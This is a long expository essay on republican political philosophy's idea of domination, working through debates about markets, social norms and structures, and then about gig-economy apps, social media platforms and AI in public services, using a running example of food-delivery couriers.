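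If the freed slaves also have no land and go hungry, their hunger is a grave problem, but on Lovett's view it is not domination, because to suffer domination is to have a master. But the law still permits slavery, so someone could enslave them again. Lovett can call this a risk of domination, while a critic who thinks the law itself dominates them can say their domination never stopped. The story does not show which description is better.

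Illegal slavery supports Lovett's view more firmly. He argues that a ban on slavery would change little between a master and a slave if the master still had enough power to control the slave. Blunt mentions people who have to work off a debt to the traffickers who smuggled them across a border. No law makes them slaves, so a theory that required domination to have official backing would exclude them. These examples show that an agent can dominate without legal support, but they do not show that only agents can dominate.

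The agent must also have a choice about whether to interfere. The conference paper *Up Close and Personal* describes a kidnapper who forces someone at gunpoint to guard a prisoner. Both the guard and the prisoner are subject to the kidnapper, and the guard does not dominate the prisoner because the guard's will is not what keeps the prisoner there.

### The coalition problem

Republicans accept that groups can dominate, and they believe that unused power is enough for domination. In 2011, Keith Dowding pointed out that for any person, some set of other people could together stop her from doing something. If this ability counts as power of the relevant kind, the republican view implies that everyone is dominated all the time and that no law can prevent it.

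Pettit and Christian List replied in the same year that only organised groups have the kind of power that domination requires. A group agent, such as a company, has ways to form common judgements and aims and to coordinate its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with an ordinary class of students, who could drive their professor out of the room if they all chose to but have not organised themselves to do so.

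Thomas Simpson raised a problem for this answer in 2017. Republicans think that a state dominates its citizens unless the people control it, as a last resort by resisting a government that breaks the constitution. But the people are not a group agent, since they disagree about many things and have no procedure that makes their judgements consistent. Simpson uses the word "team" for a collection of people who can act together for a limited purpose. If republicans say that the people have the power to resist before anyone has organised resistance, he argues, they must say the same about every other possible team. The customers in your local café could decide to throw you out, and only self-restraint prevents them, which republicans do not accept as a check.

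One of Simpson's cases is a slave with three masters, all of them kind. No master is strong enough to control the slave alone, but any two could do it together. They have not joined forces, but the slave would still be wise to please all three.

Lovett and Pettit reply that people who could together overpower someone may still be unable to coordinate. They imagine a woman who jogs through a city park every evening. Any two of the many people who live nearby could attack her successfully, and some of them may want to. But two willing neighbours cannot act as a pair unless each knows that the other is willing, each knows that the other knows, and both can see a plan, such as a place to meet. Sounding out a neighbour would be dangerous, so would-be attackers will usually not know about one another.

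Some groups have already overcome these obstacles and need only want to act. Lovett and Pettit call such a group a capable team, and Lovett later calls it a latent team. Lovett and Pettit describe a Black customer who enters a café in the American South in the early 20th century. The other customers are white, and they all know that if one of them tells him to leave, the rest will help force him out. They dominate him even if they just go on drinking their coffee.

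This also explains how the people can control a government without dominating each citizen. In a healthy democracy, people expect others to support protests against a government that breaks the constitution. They don't expect support for an attack on a random individual, and others would probably oppose anyone who proposed one. Pettit compares citizens to drivers, who together avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no shared plan to attack cyclists.

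The reply defeats the claim that everyone always suffers domination, but it is less satisfying about the three masters. Lovett and Pettit say that if the masters have no mutual understanding, they do not yet dominate the slave as a team, though a single act of defiance might lead them to form one. They accept that the slave may have good reason to fear his masters, but they attribute this fear to the probability that the masters will gain the ability to interfere, so it does not count under the eyeball test. The distinction would make very little difference to how the slave had to behave.

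### Too much domination

Even without coalitions, unchecked power seems to be everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists strong people who could overpower weaker ones, persuasive people who could talk the gullible out of their savings, and carers who could injure the people they look after. If all of them dominate others, domination is too common to be a serious complaint. Philosophers call this the problem of "cheap domination".

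Gädeke poses a dilemma about an armed mugger in a park. If the ability to shoot is enough for domination, the mugger dominates everyone within range, including a sunbather who has not noticed him. If he dominates only the person at whom he points the gun, domination requires actual interference, and republicans lose what is distinctive about their theory. Under Pettit's awareness requirement, the mugger dominates only people he has noticed, but Gädeke thinks the dilemma remains.

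Marilyn Friedman proposes to count only actual or attempted interference as domination. Victoria Costa objects that a woman who avoids her husband's interference by flattering him or keeping out of his way would then not be dominated. Republicans developed their theory to criticise exactly this kind of dependence.

Pettit's restrictions exclude many trivial cases. A stranger who could take the last seat in a café does not threaten a basic liberty, and a strong neighbour who would go to prison for assault gives you little reason for fear. But whether someone counts as dominated then depends on which liberties are basic and how much protection is adequate, and people disagree about both.

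### The verdict on the couriers

Variant A, in which one owner controls the pay on all three apps, resembles Pettit's example of the employer. The owner knows about this power and the couriers cannot check it, so it makes no difference whether the owner is too kind or too busy to use it. A fee cut is less obviously interference. Icardi explains that Pettit does not count offers as interference, because people can refuse them. If each delivery is a separate offer, cutting the fee from $5 to $4.50 only makes the offer less generous.

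Icardi's discussion of another case suggests that the owner does dominate the couriers. In that case, a boss tells an employee to wash his car or lose his job. Icardi regards this as a threat because the employee could previously keep the job without washing the car. Similarly, a courier who relies on the apps could previously go on working for $5, but the owner can take that option away, and the courier has no rival app to turn to.

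In variant B, where three companies compete, nobody has this power over the general level of pay. Lovett and Pettit use the market as an example of a mere multitude, in which many separate purchases affect prices without a common purpose. The couriers' low earnings arise in much the same way, so on this account the fall in pay is not domination. That would change if each of the three managers knew that the other two would join in a fee cut and relied on this, because they would then be acting as a team.

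Each company may still dominate its couriers in other ways. *Up Close and Personal* discusses the argument that employers cannot dominate anyone because market pressure leaves them no real choice. One reply is that even if competition determines every economic decision, an employer can still harass workers or pressure them over their political activity. The paper also denies that competition forces employers to cut costs, since lower profit is not unacceptable for them in the way that starvation is for a worker. Variant B weakens this second reply by stipulating that a company that pays more will go out of business. The first reply still applies, because a company could block a courier's account for criticising it.

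Variant C is the hardest for Pettit's account, because the program that sets the fees may not be an agent, and the people who could overrule it may not know what it is doing. Pettit defines an agent as a system that can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. A program that learns to increase profits as conditions change comes close to meeting this definition. But Pettit applies the definition to people and groups, and he also requires a dominator to be aware of its power. Nothing in the example suggests that the program is aware that couriers have choices.

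The companies could still dominate the couriers. Their managers do not need to know each courier, because *Up Close and Personal* reports that Pettit wants to count distant corporate owners as dominators even if they know their workers only as numbers on a page. So a manager who cannot explain the $4.50 fee but knows how to override the program has the same power as a manager in variant B.

The awareness requirement causes trouble when the program penalizes couriers in a way that nobody at the company knows about. Suppose it learns to send couriers less work after each refusal because they then refuse fewer badly paid orders. No manager intended this penalty or has noticed it. On Pettit's account, the company does not have this power over the couriers until someone there finds out. The penalty does not count as interference either, because he holds that agents interfere knowingly. A company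 that never examines its software would therefore dominate its couriers less than one that does, although the couriers would lose the same work.

Pettit thinks people can have a claim of justice against the state even when nobody is to blame for their situation, as when a new technology makes hard-earned skills redundant. The state may be only a bystander, but it can put things right. He favours laws that give people the resources they need, partly so that others cannot use their poverty to draw them into contracts in which they are likely to be dominated. The couriers in variants B and C could make such a claim for a minimum fee or income support without first finding out who, if anyone, dominates them.

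## Whether markets and social norms can dominate

On Pettit's account, the fall in the couriers' pay in variant B is not domination, because none of the competing companies controls the general level of pay. Other philosophers think this account misses something important about markets, laws and customs. Some treat a whole class of owners as the dominators, while others hold that people can be dominated without having a master.

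### Free to leave one employer but not all of them

The argument about markets goes back to the American labour movement. The Knights of Labor, founded by Philadelphia garment workers in 1869, became the largest workers' organisation in the 19th-century United States. *From Slavery to the Cooperative Commonwealth* (Gourevitch, 2015) describes their attempt in 1887 to organise sugar workers, most of them Black, around Thibodaux in Louisiana. Some plantations paid 50 cents a day in pasteboard tickets, which workers could spend only at overpriced plantation stores. Thousands went on strike. The state militia broke the strike, and white vigilantes then killed an unknown number of workers and their relatives.

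Tickets like these tie a worker to one employer, who is then a master in Pettit's sense. But the Knights objected to wage labour in general, even for workers who could change employers freely. They wanted to replace it with cooperatives that workers would own and run.

Gourevitch's *Labor Republicanism and the Transformation of Work* (2013) develops their objection into a theory of structural domination. People who own no land, tools or business can leave any particular employer but must work for some employer. They may not steal and cannot count on charity, and although a few may become owners, not everyone can. They therefore have no reasonable alternative to selling their labour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is already true of someone looking for a first job, so the power of a particular boss cannot explain it.

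Gourevitch still thinks that agents do the dominating. Workers have many masters, namely all the owners of productive assets. These owners need not intend anything towards a particular worker, as long as they intend to defend the unequal private ownership that leaves workers dependent on them.

Pettit and Lovett see a competitive labour market as a model of non-domination. If workers can easily leave a bad employer, no employer can impose much on them. Some republicans would also give everyone a basic income, whether or not they work, so that nobody has to take a job to survive. Gourevitch thinks this is not enough, because it offers an escape from work without giving workers control over it.

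*Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* (Bryan, 2022) defends the conclusion but repairs the argument. One problem, which Tom O'Shea raised, is that nobody had explained what makes an alternative "reasonable". It was unclear, for example, whether someone who could live on a relative's money for a while had a reasonable alternative. Bryan starts from the philosopher G. A. Cohen's test, which counts an alternative as unacceptable if it is both worse than the current option and particularly bad. An alternative could count as particularly bad if it would mean going without a basic need. By this test, a student who delivers food for spare cash probably has a reasonable alternative, but a former warehouse worker with rent to pay may not.

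The other problem is that people can have a reasonable alternative to employment and still depend on the owners of large businesses. Someone who develops phone apps may have no employer, but needs Apple or Google to accept the apps and has little influence over the companies' terms. Cities can be in a similar position. When Amazon was choosing a site for its second headquarters in 2017, 238 US cities made bids, which included tax incentives, an exclusive airport lounge and new street names.

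Bryan therefore adds an "independent production criterion", which has two parts. The first is how far people rely on the cooperation or permission of others to meet their needs through productive work. The second is how far they can force those others to take their interests into account, both in deciding whether to cooperate and in setting the terms. Reliance is harmless if people have enough control over its terms, but without that control it becomes dependence, which is what Bryan means by structural domination.

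Owning some equipment does not guarantee independence. Cohen's example was a garment worker who must bring her own sewing machine to the job, and a courier who owns a bicycle is in much the same position. A small basic income would not help much either. Bryan notes that some pilot schemes pay around $6,000 a year, about enough for a US household's groceries. A courier who works 2,000 hours a year loses $9,750 when hourly earnings fall from $15 to about $10.13, so $6,000 would not cover the loss.

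This version no longer requires anyone to have a power to interfere. It also covers people who do not know that others depend on them. Under Pettit's awareness requirement, a company could dominate its couriers less by never examining its software, and this version avoids that awkward result. But almost everyone in a modern economy relies on strangers, so much depends on how much control is enough, and Bryan gives only a partial answer. He accepts that many of the cases he adds are less serious than being forced to work for someone.

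### Markets that bind owners too

In variant B, the managers have no more control over the general level of pay than the couriers do. The political theorist William Clare Roberts attributes to Karl Marx a theory on which the market dominates both groups. In an interview for Truthout's *Dismantling Domination*, he says that domination was Marx's main concern, and that economic inequality both results from domination and fosters it.

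Roberts compares the market to a slave owner, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Slaves cannot act on their own judgement because everything depends on the owner's will. Similarly, producers may have views about what is worth making, but they must make whatever brings the most profit or lose their business to someone who does. Slaves also cannot challenge the owner's decisions. Producers can challenge their rivals with better or cheaper goods, but doing so only reinforces the market.

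Owners and workers need not suffer equally under the market's domination. *Impersonal Domination in Marx's Capital*, a paper on two recent interpretations of Marx, distinguishes the capitalist class's domination of workers from the market's impersonal domination. In the interview reprinted by Socialist Viewpoint, Roberts likewise holds that the market's domination transforms other kinds of domination without replacing them. An employer can have power over workers while being under the market's power, so a company may still dominate its workers even if its manager is right that competition left no choice.

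Critics reply that people are also vulnerable to hurricanes, yet nobody thinks hurricanes dominate them. Unlike hurricanes, markets consist of human decisions and operate under rules that people can change. That is a good reason to hold people accountable for a market's effects. It does not show that a market has anything like a master's power, because a market, unlike a master, cannot decide anything, including whether to be kinder. The claim that nobody can challenge the market is also true only for people acting within it, since a legislature could still set a minimum delivery fee.

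### The mugger in the park

Republicans often treat an armed mugger as an obvious dominator, but Gädeke raised the dilemma that the mugger seems to dominate either everyone within range or only the person he points the gun at. Pettit's conditions do not remove the problem. Even if they rule out cases where the mugger has left his gun at home or has not noticed the person, a sunbather he has noticed would suffer the same domination as someone held at gunpoint.

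Gädeke's solution is that the mugger might not dominate anyone, even at gunpoint. An ordinary mugger has "opportunistic" power, which he loses as soon as someone who can stop him turns up. Dominators have "robust" power, which survives such changes because it depends on social norms and practices. Under traditional marriage law, for example, a husband dominated his wife because the law made her economically dependent on him and he could use his strength without fear of punishment, not just because he was stronger.

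She then imagines a sexist society that tolerates the mugging of women. The mugger dominates every woman he has noticed, including those he leaves alone. He could overpower men just as easily, but he does not dominate them because he would be punished for mugging them. In a society that punished all muggings, he would dominate nobody, however dangerous he was.

The mugger's power over women also depends on everyone who excuses his behaviour or looks away. Gädeke calls them "peripheral agents", a term from the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg. The mugger would have no robust power without them, but they do not themselves dominate the women. His domination consists in his position, so he would still dominate women even if he regretted having that position.

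All this concerns what Gädeke calls interpersonal domination, in which a particular person has the power. She also describes a woman who avoids relationships with men, works at a helpdesk for women and lives in a women's housing project. No man is in a position to interfere with her, but advertisements, films and remarks in the street still treat her as an object for men, and she has no say in the norms behind them. Gädeke calls this systemic domination, the disempowerment people suffer beyond their relation to any particular dominator. A woman in the park can escape interpersonal domination by hiding behind a tree, but the norms still apply to her there. Systemic domination comes from the daily behaviour of countless peripheral agents, so Gädeke does not have to treat the system as another agent with its own will.

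Some norms constrain people without dominating them. The rules of a language constrain everyone who speaks it, but all speakers help to shape them, and they do not usually give one group power at another's expense. Under this distinction, not every social constraint counts as domination, but markets are harder to classify because price competition restricts the three delivery companies as well as the couriers. To show systemic domination, we would need to find norms that deny couriers a standing other people have, perhaps a general assumption that they should have no voice in how the apps set pay.

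Gädeke's claim that a man holding a gun to your head does not dominate you will be hard for many people to accept, though she does not deny that he wrongs you. She distinguishes his power from domination because otherwise domination looks like the work of isolated wrongdoers. A long kidnapping is a harder case for her. She treats it as a possible limiting case and says we would need to ask why the neighbours noticed nothing or the police did not respond. Those questions may have innocent answers if the kidnapper hid his victim well, and the victim would still have spent years under his control.

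### Whether structures dominate or only enable

Pettit and Lovett can accept almost everything Gädeke observes about sexist norms and still deny that the norms dominate. On their view, agents dominate by means of structures. Pettit would say that the woman in the housing project is at risk of domination but does not yet suffer it. Rafeeq Hasan calls this the facilitation view because it holds that structures only make domination easier.

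The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the political theorist Sharon Krause, whose mother insisted that she take smaller, more ladylike steps. On the facilitation view, if anyone dominated the child, it was her mother, and the ideology behind this rule was only a source of the mother's power. But the mother had probably learned the same rule as a girl, and it restricted her too, so one might say that the ideology dominated them both.

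Hasan (2021), in *Republicanism and Structural Domination*, argues that it is institutions that dominate, so the institution of slavery dominates the slave and labour law dominates the worker. He objects that the facilitation view makes a slave owner essentially the same as a bandit, since both can force people to obey and differ only in the means they use. Hasan considers the difference between them central, because society recognises the slave owner's right to give orders. He goes further than Gädeke in denying that individuals as such ever dominate. According to the encyclopedia, he says that slavery would have been "mere force" if nobody had ever regarded the owners' power as legitimate.

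This view handles Lovett's imaginary society well, where the law still permits slavery after the masters have freed their slaves. Hasan can say the freed slaves are still dominated, because the law treats them as people others may own. He has more trouble with the migrants who must work off a debt to traffickers. If no institution or custom supports the traffickers, he must call the migrants' condition force rather than domination, even if they live exactly as slaves do.

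Both sides could support the same law against slavery, so the dispute is partly about words. But they disagree about whether people who currently have no master are dominated. If Pettit is right, a woman who avoids every powerful man has escaped domination, though she may have given up a lot to do so. Gädeke would say that she still lacks the standing men have, and that only a change in the norms could give it to her.

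### Dominators, dominated and regulators

In *The Capitalist Cage*, Vrousalis takes a middle position. He thinks people who say structures dominate confuse the dominator with the conditions that make domination possible. But he also thinks a description of structural domination must include a third party, which he calls the regulator.

He imagines a man who finds a woman in a pit. The man could easily help her out, but he demands an extortionate price. He would have done the same to another man, so this is domination between two individuals and has nothing to do with sex. Now suppose someone goes around pushing only women into pits. If the man makes the same demand, the domination is structural and sexist, because this regulator has put women in general at men's mercy.

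A regulator can be an agent, a role or a norm that people have internalised. According to Vrousalis, capitalists dominate workers under capitalism, and the state is the main regulator because it enforces property rights and contracts. To count as a regulator, a person must at least be able, in principle, to understand what they do as a move within the institution, so merely helping to cause domination is not enough. In Vrousalis's example, someone trips over a wire and accidentally causes the death of a feminist revolution's leader. Patriarchy survives as a result, but tripping does not make that person a regulator.

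Regulators restrict dominators as well as the people under them. Prison guards, for example, have to follow rules, but Vrousalis denies that this makes them unfree. He disagrees with Roberts on this point. In variant B, competition may force the companies to cut the fee, but on Vrousalis's view they can still be dominators without being dominated themselves.

He uses another prison example, with 990 prisoners and 10 guards, to explain how capitalists can have power as a group without acting as one. Prisoners can become guards by squeezing through gaps in their cells, but the gaps are so few that guards remain about 1% of the population. Nobody planned this, and each guard gains from the prison and enforces discipline out of self-interest, perhaps expecting the other guards not to bother. The guards have collective power over the prisoners but no shared intention to use it. The example also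 supports Gourevitch's point about owners, since any one prisoner might become a guard but not all of them can.

The example does not explain what stops guards from leaving the work to others. Vrousalis suggests that they might watch and punish one another, but he thinks the exact answer does not matter here, although it affects his disagreement with Pettit. Guards who know that the others will back them up look like what Lovett and Pettit call a capable team, and both philosophers already accept that such a team can dominate. If the guards lack that support, the prisoners may face ten separate dominators, and it is less clear that the guards have any further power as a group.

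### Cordelli's criticism and a reply

Gourevitch, Bryan and Vrousalis are among the "radical republicans", who use the idea of domination to criticise capitalism. In 2025, the political theorist Chiara Cordelli argued that they had not established three claims: that owners always dominate, that owners' power over workers is domination at all, and that this domination makes capitalism a structural injustice. A reply in the same journal defends all three.

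Cordelli's first objection is that owning a factory does not by itself give anyone power over workers. The factory must also attract investment, which depends on what investors expect it to earn. In the early 1980s, high interest rates led investors to hold on to their money, and factories closed across the American Rust Belt. The machines still worked, but their owners no longer had workers to command. The reply is that someone who owned every well in a town could make people work for water without controlling why they valued it. In the same way, employers can control workers without controlling investors' expectations. This is a good answer for businesses that stay open, but it shows only that some owners must dominate for capitalism to keep going, not that every owner does.

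Her second objection is that an employer who offers a job adds an option and takes none away. The offer may exploit a desperate person, but on Pettit's definition it is not interference. She finds Bryan's idea of dependence more promising, but thinks it applies too broadly. A rich New Yorker who lives on rents also depends on markets she cannot control, so she would be dominated too. Bryan could answer that his test concerns basic needs, and that wealthy people rely less on others to meet them.

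The reply instead accepts the objection and gives up both definitions. It relies on the idea that free and equal people could not justify to one another a system that makes some of them servants of others. According to the reply, private ownership of businesses does this, so even a democratic vote could not make it legitimate. People who think an ordinary job is not servitude will reject the argument at that step.

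Cordelli's third objection is a dilemma. If owners dominate by intentionally supporting an unjust system, it is hard to say who the dominators are. A pensioner may put savings into a fund without intending anything about workers, while a worker who owns nothing may vote to protect private property. If instead the market dominates without anyone intending it, she thinks the domination is no more unjust than a hurricane.

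The reply agrees that markets cannot dominate, but argues that a group can wrong people even when none of its members does so individually. In its example, two sunbathers see a child drowning. They can save her only if one swims north and the other south, and anyone who swims alone will break a hand and fail. Each reasonably but wrongly believes that the other will not help, so neither swims. Neither has a duty to swim alone, but the reply holds that they have a duty to save her together. Likewise, capitalists might together wrong workers, even though no single capitalist could end the system by giving up profits.

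If the sunbathers had that duty, they must have been able to save the child together. But Lovett and Pettit denied that the neighbours of the woman who jogs in the park have this kind of joint ability. If the sunbathers have it, the neighbours seem to have it too, and the coalition problem returns.

Cordelli thinks the distinctive wrong of capitalism is alienation, because private investors decide what a society will become and its citizens cannot see the result as their own doing. She compares this to a computer that makes the major decisions in your life, such as whether to have children. It decides transparently and on grounds you could accept, but you have no part in the decision. The reply argues that a free people could not legitimately authorise such a machine to govern them, any more than a person could make a binding contract to become a slave. Both sides therefore think that good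 decisions alone would not make the arrangement acceptable.

### How the accounts apply to the couriers

None of these philosophers discusses the courier example, so the verdicts in the table are inferred from their theories. For Gourevitch, couriers with no reasonable alternative already suffered domination at $15 an hour, and the fee cut is a consequence of that domination. The other accounts also concern the couriers' position rather than the particular fee, so none of them gives much weight to the difference between variant B, where the companies' programs follow a written rule, and variant C, where the programs learn to set fees. Vrousalis might have to ask whether a learning program could be a regulator. It probably could not, since nothing in the example suggests it understands its choices as moves within an institution. The state and the norms of the market would still fill that role.

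| Account | Who or what dominates | Must anyone intend it? | Can those on top suffer it too? | Variants B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gourevitch | Owners of productive assets | Owners must intend to defend unequal ownership | Not as owners | Domination in both, if couriers must work for some owner |
| Bryan | Those whose cooperation others need and cannot control | No | Yes, if they depend on others in the same way | Domination in both, if couriers depend on the apps for basic needs |
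| Roberts | The market | No | Yes | Domination of couriers and companies in both |
| Gädeke | People in powerful positions, or norms that many people uphold | No, but interpersonal domination requires awareness | Not through norms that empower them | Systemic domination in both, if norms deny couriers equal standing |
| Hasan | Institutions | No | Only through an institution that gives them lower standing | Domination in both, if labour law gives couriers lower standing |
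| Vrousalis | Capitalists, with the state as main regulator | No shared intention | No, though the structure restricts them | Domination by the companies in both |

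## Arguments that automated systems dominate workers and citizens

Gourevitch, Gädeke and Vrousalis developed their accounts to explain wage labour and sexism. Other writers have since applied similar ideas to software that manages workers, ranks political speech or helps decide who gets medical care. They mostly agree that people who rely on this software are subject to power they cannot check, but disagree about where it lies. Some locate it in the companies that own the software, some in the business models and technical infrastructure behind it, and some in automated systems that people can hardly avoid.

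### Companies and the workers they manage by app

*Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* (Muldoon and Raekstad 2023) gives the most detailed argument about work. It defines people as suffering algorithmic domination if and only if they are subject to a dominating power and an algorithm directly determines, at least in part, how that power operates. "Directly" means that the algorithm can give people instructions without a human interpreting them or making a decision in between. A manager who reads a program's suggested schedule and then decides who works on Sunday may dominate the staff, but this is not algorithmic domination.

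An algorithm contributes to domination only if there is a dominating power for it to carry out. Muldoon and Raekstad think that in food delivery and ride-hailing, this power belongs to the company's owners and managers, whom they call "bosses". Bosses control what workers know, which tasks they do and how, and what rewards or punishments they receive. Human managers have always had these three powers, but Muldoon and Raekstad argue that algorithms increase all of them.

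Uber drivers in a 2016 study by Rosenblat and Stark could see a passenger's average rating before accepting a trip, but not the destination, so they could not tell whether the trip was worth taking. App workers often cannot find out whether a person or a program made a decision about them, and those who ask the company tend to get a template reply. Companies have engineers and a record of every trip, while workers compare notes in WhatsApp and Facebook groups to guess how the system works.

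The apps also influence which tasks people do, and when, through dynamic pricing, which changes the pay for each job from moment to moment. A company can adjust its offers to each worker's past behaviour, which a handful of human managers could not do for thousands of people. The software's demand forecasts are often wrong, so a driver may drive to an area for a bonus that has gone by the time she arrives.

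Customers' ratings help determine which workers get rewards, such as guaranteed hourly pay, and whose accounts the company closes. One driver described being "at the mercy of random people", and drivers with an average rating below 4.7 feared losing their jobs. An algorithm deleted some workers' accounts without warning, and those workers had no right to contest the decision.

Muldoon and Raekstad conclude that app workers often suffer more domination than ordinary employees, because a boss who can interfere in more ways dominates more. This depends on what counts as interference. Closing an account and penalizing workers for refusing jobs clearly count. Dynamic pricing is less clear. Muldoon and Raekstad treat it as replacing an option with a worse one, but it sometimes raises pay, and Pettit does not count offers as interference. Their evidence also comes largely from studies published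 between 2015 and 2021, before the EU's Platform Work Directive.

Muldoon and Raekstad describe a company's owners and managers as a group agent because they share an intention to manage workers through this system. This keeps their account close to Pettit's and explains why they don't trust voluntary promises to treat workers better, since a company that keeps such a promise still has the power to break it. But it also limits their argument. In variant B of the courier example, the three rival companies are separate group agents, and none of them controls the general level of pay. To call the fall to $10.13 an hour domination, Muldoon and Raekstad would have to rely on Gourevitch's structural argument, which they accept.

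Muldoon and Raekstad also consider systems that run without any human involvement. In an example they take from Blunt, a legislator sets up a regime of automata to dominate people and dies soon afterwards. They call this algorithmic domination but decline to say whether only agents can dominate. Leaving that question open is awkward, because the only agent who could be the dominator in this case is dead.

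Their answer about the workplace is clearer. Even if a company automated everything, its bosses would be the dominators, because they chose the system and keep it running. This answer covers variant C. It also covers a penalty that no manager has noticed, because their definition of domination, unlike Pettit's, does not require awareness.

If the problem is who controls the software, workers could keep using it but change who controls it. Muldoon and Raekstad's main example is CoopCycle, a European federation of delivery co-operatives. Its software takes orders, matches them with couriers by location and estimates delivery times, much as a commercial app does. But the couriers own the business, so they can decide together how fast deliveries should be and what the software should optimize. Muldoon and Raekstad admit that rivals that pay lower wages might drive co-operatives out of business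 or force them to adopt the same practices. A co-operative's managers might also come to dominate members who take little part in its decisions.

The courier example suggests a further limit. Suppose one of the three apps in variant B becomes a co-operative, keeps its 900 orders an hour and admits only 300 of the city's 1,200 couriers. Competition leaves it no spare profit, so it pays the usual $4.50 an order. Each member makes three deliveries an hour and earns $13.50. The other 900 couriers now share 1,800 orders, which gives them two deliveries and $9 an hour each. The members no longer have a boss, but their entire increase in pay comes from the couriers outside the co-operative. If it admitted 400 members, everyone would earn $10.13 an hour, as before.

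Hickson (2023), in *Freedom, domination and the gig economy*, also argues that gig workers are open to domination because of their precarious legal and economic status, but his remedy is less ambitious. He would strengthen workers' rights and protections within existing labour markets. Such protections could cover all 1,200 couriers, not only the members of one co-operative.

### Social media companies and citizens

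Aytac (2022) argues in *Digital Domination* that companies can also have power over people as citizens. Pettit thinks democracy depends on citizens who watch the government and contest its decisions. Much of this now happens on social media, so a company that can remove a post or close an account can interfere with a political right. In 2020, for example, Twitter suspended the account of Lawyers for Civil Rights, a Boston non-profit, after the group posted support for Black Lives Matter. Aytac's argument applies even if moderators decide such cases well, because citizens still have no control over the decisions.

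The companies also decide which posts people see. Aytac thinks citizens should be able to choose how they argue with one another. Someone might want to exchange reasons with opponents about euthanasia but take an uncompromising stand against racists. If a company's ranking program promotes outrage because outrage keeps people on the site, exchanging reasons takes more time and patience. Aytac would object just as much to a program that promoted only civil discussion, because that would make confrontation harder.

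Pettit distinguishes public domination, by the state, from private domination, by other people or companies. Aytac instead classifies domination by the choices at stake. A husband who controls his wife's housework dominates her within the family, but if he can also stop her from exercising her political rights, he dominates her as a citizen. Aytac calls private power of this second kind quasi-public domination. Pettit relies on a democratic state to protect people from private domination, but the state may be unable to do so if private companies control the means by which citizens hold it to account.

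One objection is that social media have given ordinary people more of a voice. Aytac replies that a loan also widens the borrower's options but may give the lender power over the borrower. Another objection is that democratic states already regulate these companies. He points out that laws use disputed terms such as "hate speech" and leave the companies to apply them, and that technology changes faster than legislation.

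Aytac's argument about ranking is weaker than his argument about removing posts, because the evidence on whether ranking programs polarise people is mixed. He accepts that the claim may hold for only some users. Hamilton (2025), in a later paper with the same main title, *Digital Domination*, acknowledges research that dispels some of these fears but replies that a power to influence people compromises their freedom even if nobody uses it. But if a company could hardly change anyone's views however it ranked their posts, it would have little of this power, used or unused.

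Hamilton is most useful on politics across borders, where he argues that national governments struggle to hold multinational companies to account and calls for supranational institutions that can. Before an important election in Turkey, Elon Musk complied with the political leadership's demands to censor some posts on his platform. The people affected had no authority over his decision, but because the company was giving way to a government, it is not obvious whether the company or the government dominated them. *Flood the Zone with Shit* (2025) applies the same republican idea of freedom to disinformation and echo chambers.

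### Infrastructure and habit

Aytac keeps Pettit's focus on agents because he thinks social media companies' power is centralised and under their intentional control. Bernd Hoeksema considers this focus incomplete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that domination in digital space gives us reason to move towards structural accounts. He would give priority to the business models and technical systems that put particular companies in a position to dominate people, though he does not deny that those companies dominate them.

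A social network or ride-hailing app becomes more useful as more people join (a network effect). Investors may therefore accept years of losses while a platform grows, expecting profits once people depend on it. By then, drivers may need it for their income and public bodies may rely on its technology. Aytac also notes that network effects favour monopoly among platforms, unlike in conventional media. A publicly funded social network would be harder to establish than a publicly funded newspaper, because people's friends would not easily move to it.

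Technology can also affect what people accept as normal. Hoeksema draws on Michael Thompson's *The two faces of domination in republican political theory* (2018) for this point. Thompson calls domination "extractive" when it lets some people benefit from others, such as from their labour. Constitutive domination works through norms, institutions and values that lead people to accept others' power as legitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Thompson thinks most republicans rely too much on examples from slavery and despotism, in which rulers depended on the threat of violence. When people regard an arrangement as natural, threats are less necessary, and people may not see the power over them as arbitrary.

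People who accept a website's consent notice, for example, have given permission in a sense, but they have gained no control over what the company does next. These notices are often too long to read, refusing may mean going without the service, and people get used to clicking "accept".

Leaving is often a poor remedy too. Someone who quits a social network loses their audience there, which Aytac considers an unacceptable loss for people who want to participate effectively in politics. Hamilton points out that Google collects data through email and document storage that many people need for work. Even people who leave still live under laws made by politicians whom other users helped to elect. Hoeksema therefore favours more far-reaching changes, such as regulating essential platforms as public utilities and supporting communally owned alternatives.

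Constitutive domination is hard to detect, however. Many app workers say they like being able to log on when they choose. A courier who says this may have absorbed the company's advertising, or she may need to collect her children from school. Thompson's criterion is whether a group at the top shapes the norms in its own interest. This is sensible, but applying it requires evidence about how people came to hold their views. It also implies that a particular group does the dominating, so the account is less impersonal than it first appears.

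### Systems that people can hardly avoid

Hospitals, banks, courts and public services are much harder to do without than a social network, which people can leave with some difficulty. Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, argues that AI in these sectors gives rise to domination because people need the services to exercise their basic liberties. For example, a patient who does not receive the care she needs may be unable to find a job. If nobody can hold the AI system's developers and users to account, they have unchecked power over care she cannot do without.

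One common proposal is to make AI systems explain their decisions. Maas thinks explanations are necessary for accountability but not sufficient. Maas imagines a dictator who tells his subjects when, how and why he will interfere with them. They would understand his decisions but could not change them. Consulting the public has the same weakness if developers can ignore what people say. Maas wants laws that give citizens "participation teeth", meaning formal powers to make developers and the organisations that use their systems take citizens into account.

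This proposal would be most effective if the law specified who is accountable to whom. A hospital that buys a program may understand it no better than the patients do, while the developer may never learn that a particular patient exists. Maas places both on the powerful side of the relationship, but they are separate organisations that may each control only part of the decision. In the dissertation *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas (2025) traces developers' domination to their decision-making power, to technical limits such as opacity, and to social structures that strengthen developers and weaken the people their systems affect.

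Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram are more optimistic. As Hamilton reports, they argue that automated government could reduce domination, because a program can apply a rule without an official's discretion and is not affected by hunger, pride or mood. They add that citizens must have equal influence over the program and be able to challenge its decisions, which is close to what Maas asks for. The two sides therefore seem to disagree less about what would make an automated system acceptable than about whether automation is more likely to help or harm.

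In his blog post *Algorithmic Micro-Domination* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018), the philosopher John Danaher considers much smaller decisions, borrowing the idea of micro-domination from Tom O'Shea's work on disability. People who live in a care institution may depend on others' goodwill to get up, eat, use the bathroom or go outside. Each decision is too minor to contest in court, but together they have a major effect on a person's life. Danaher thinks something similar happens when apps tell people when to wake up, which way to drive and when to go for a run.

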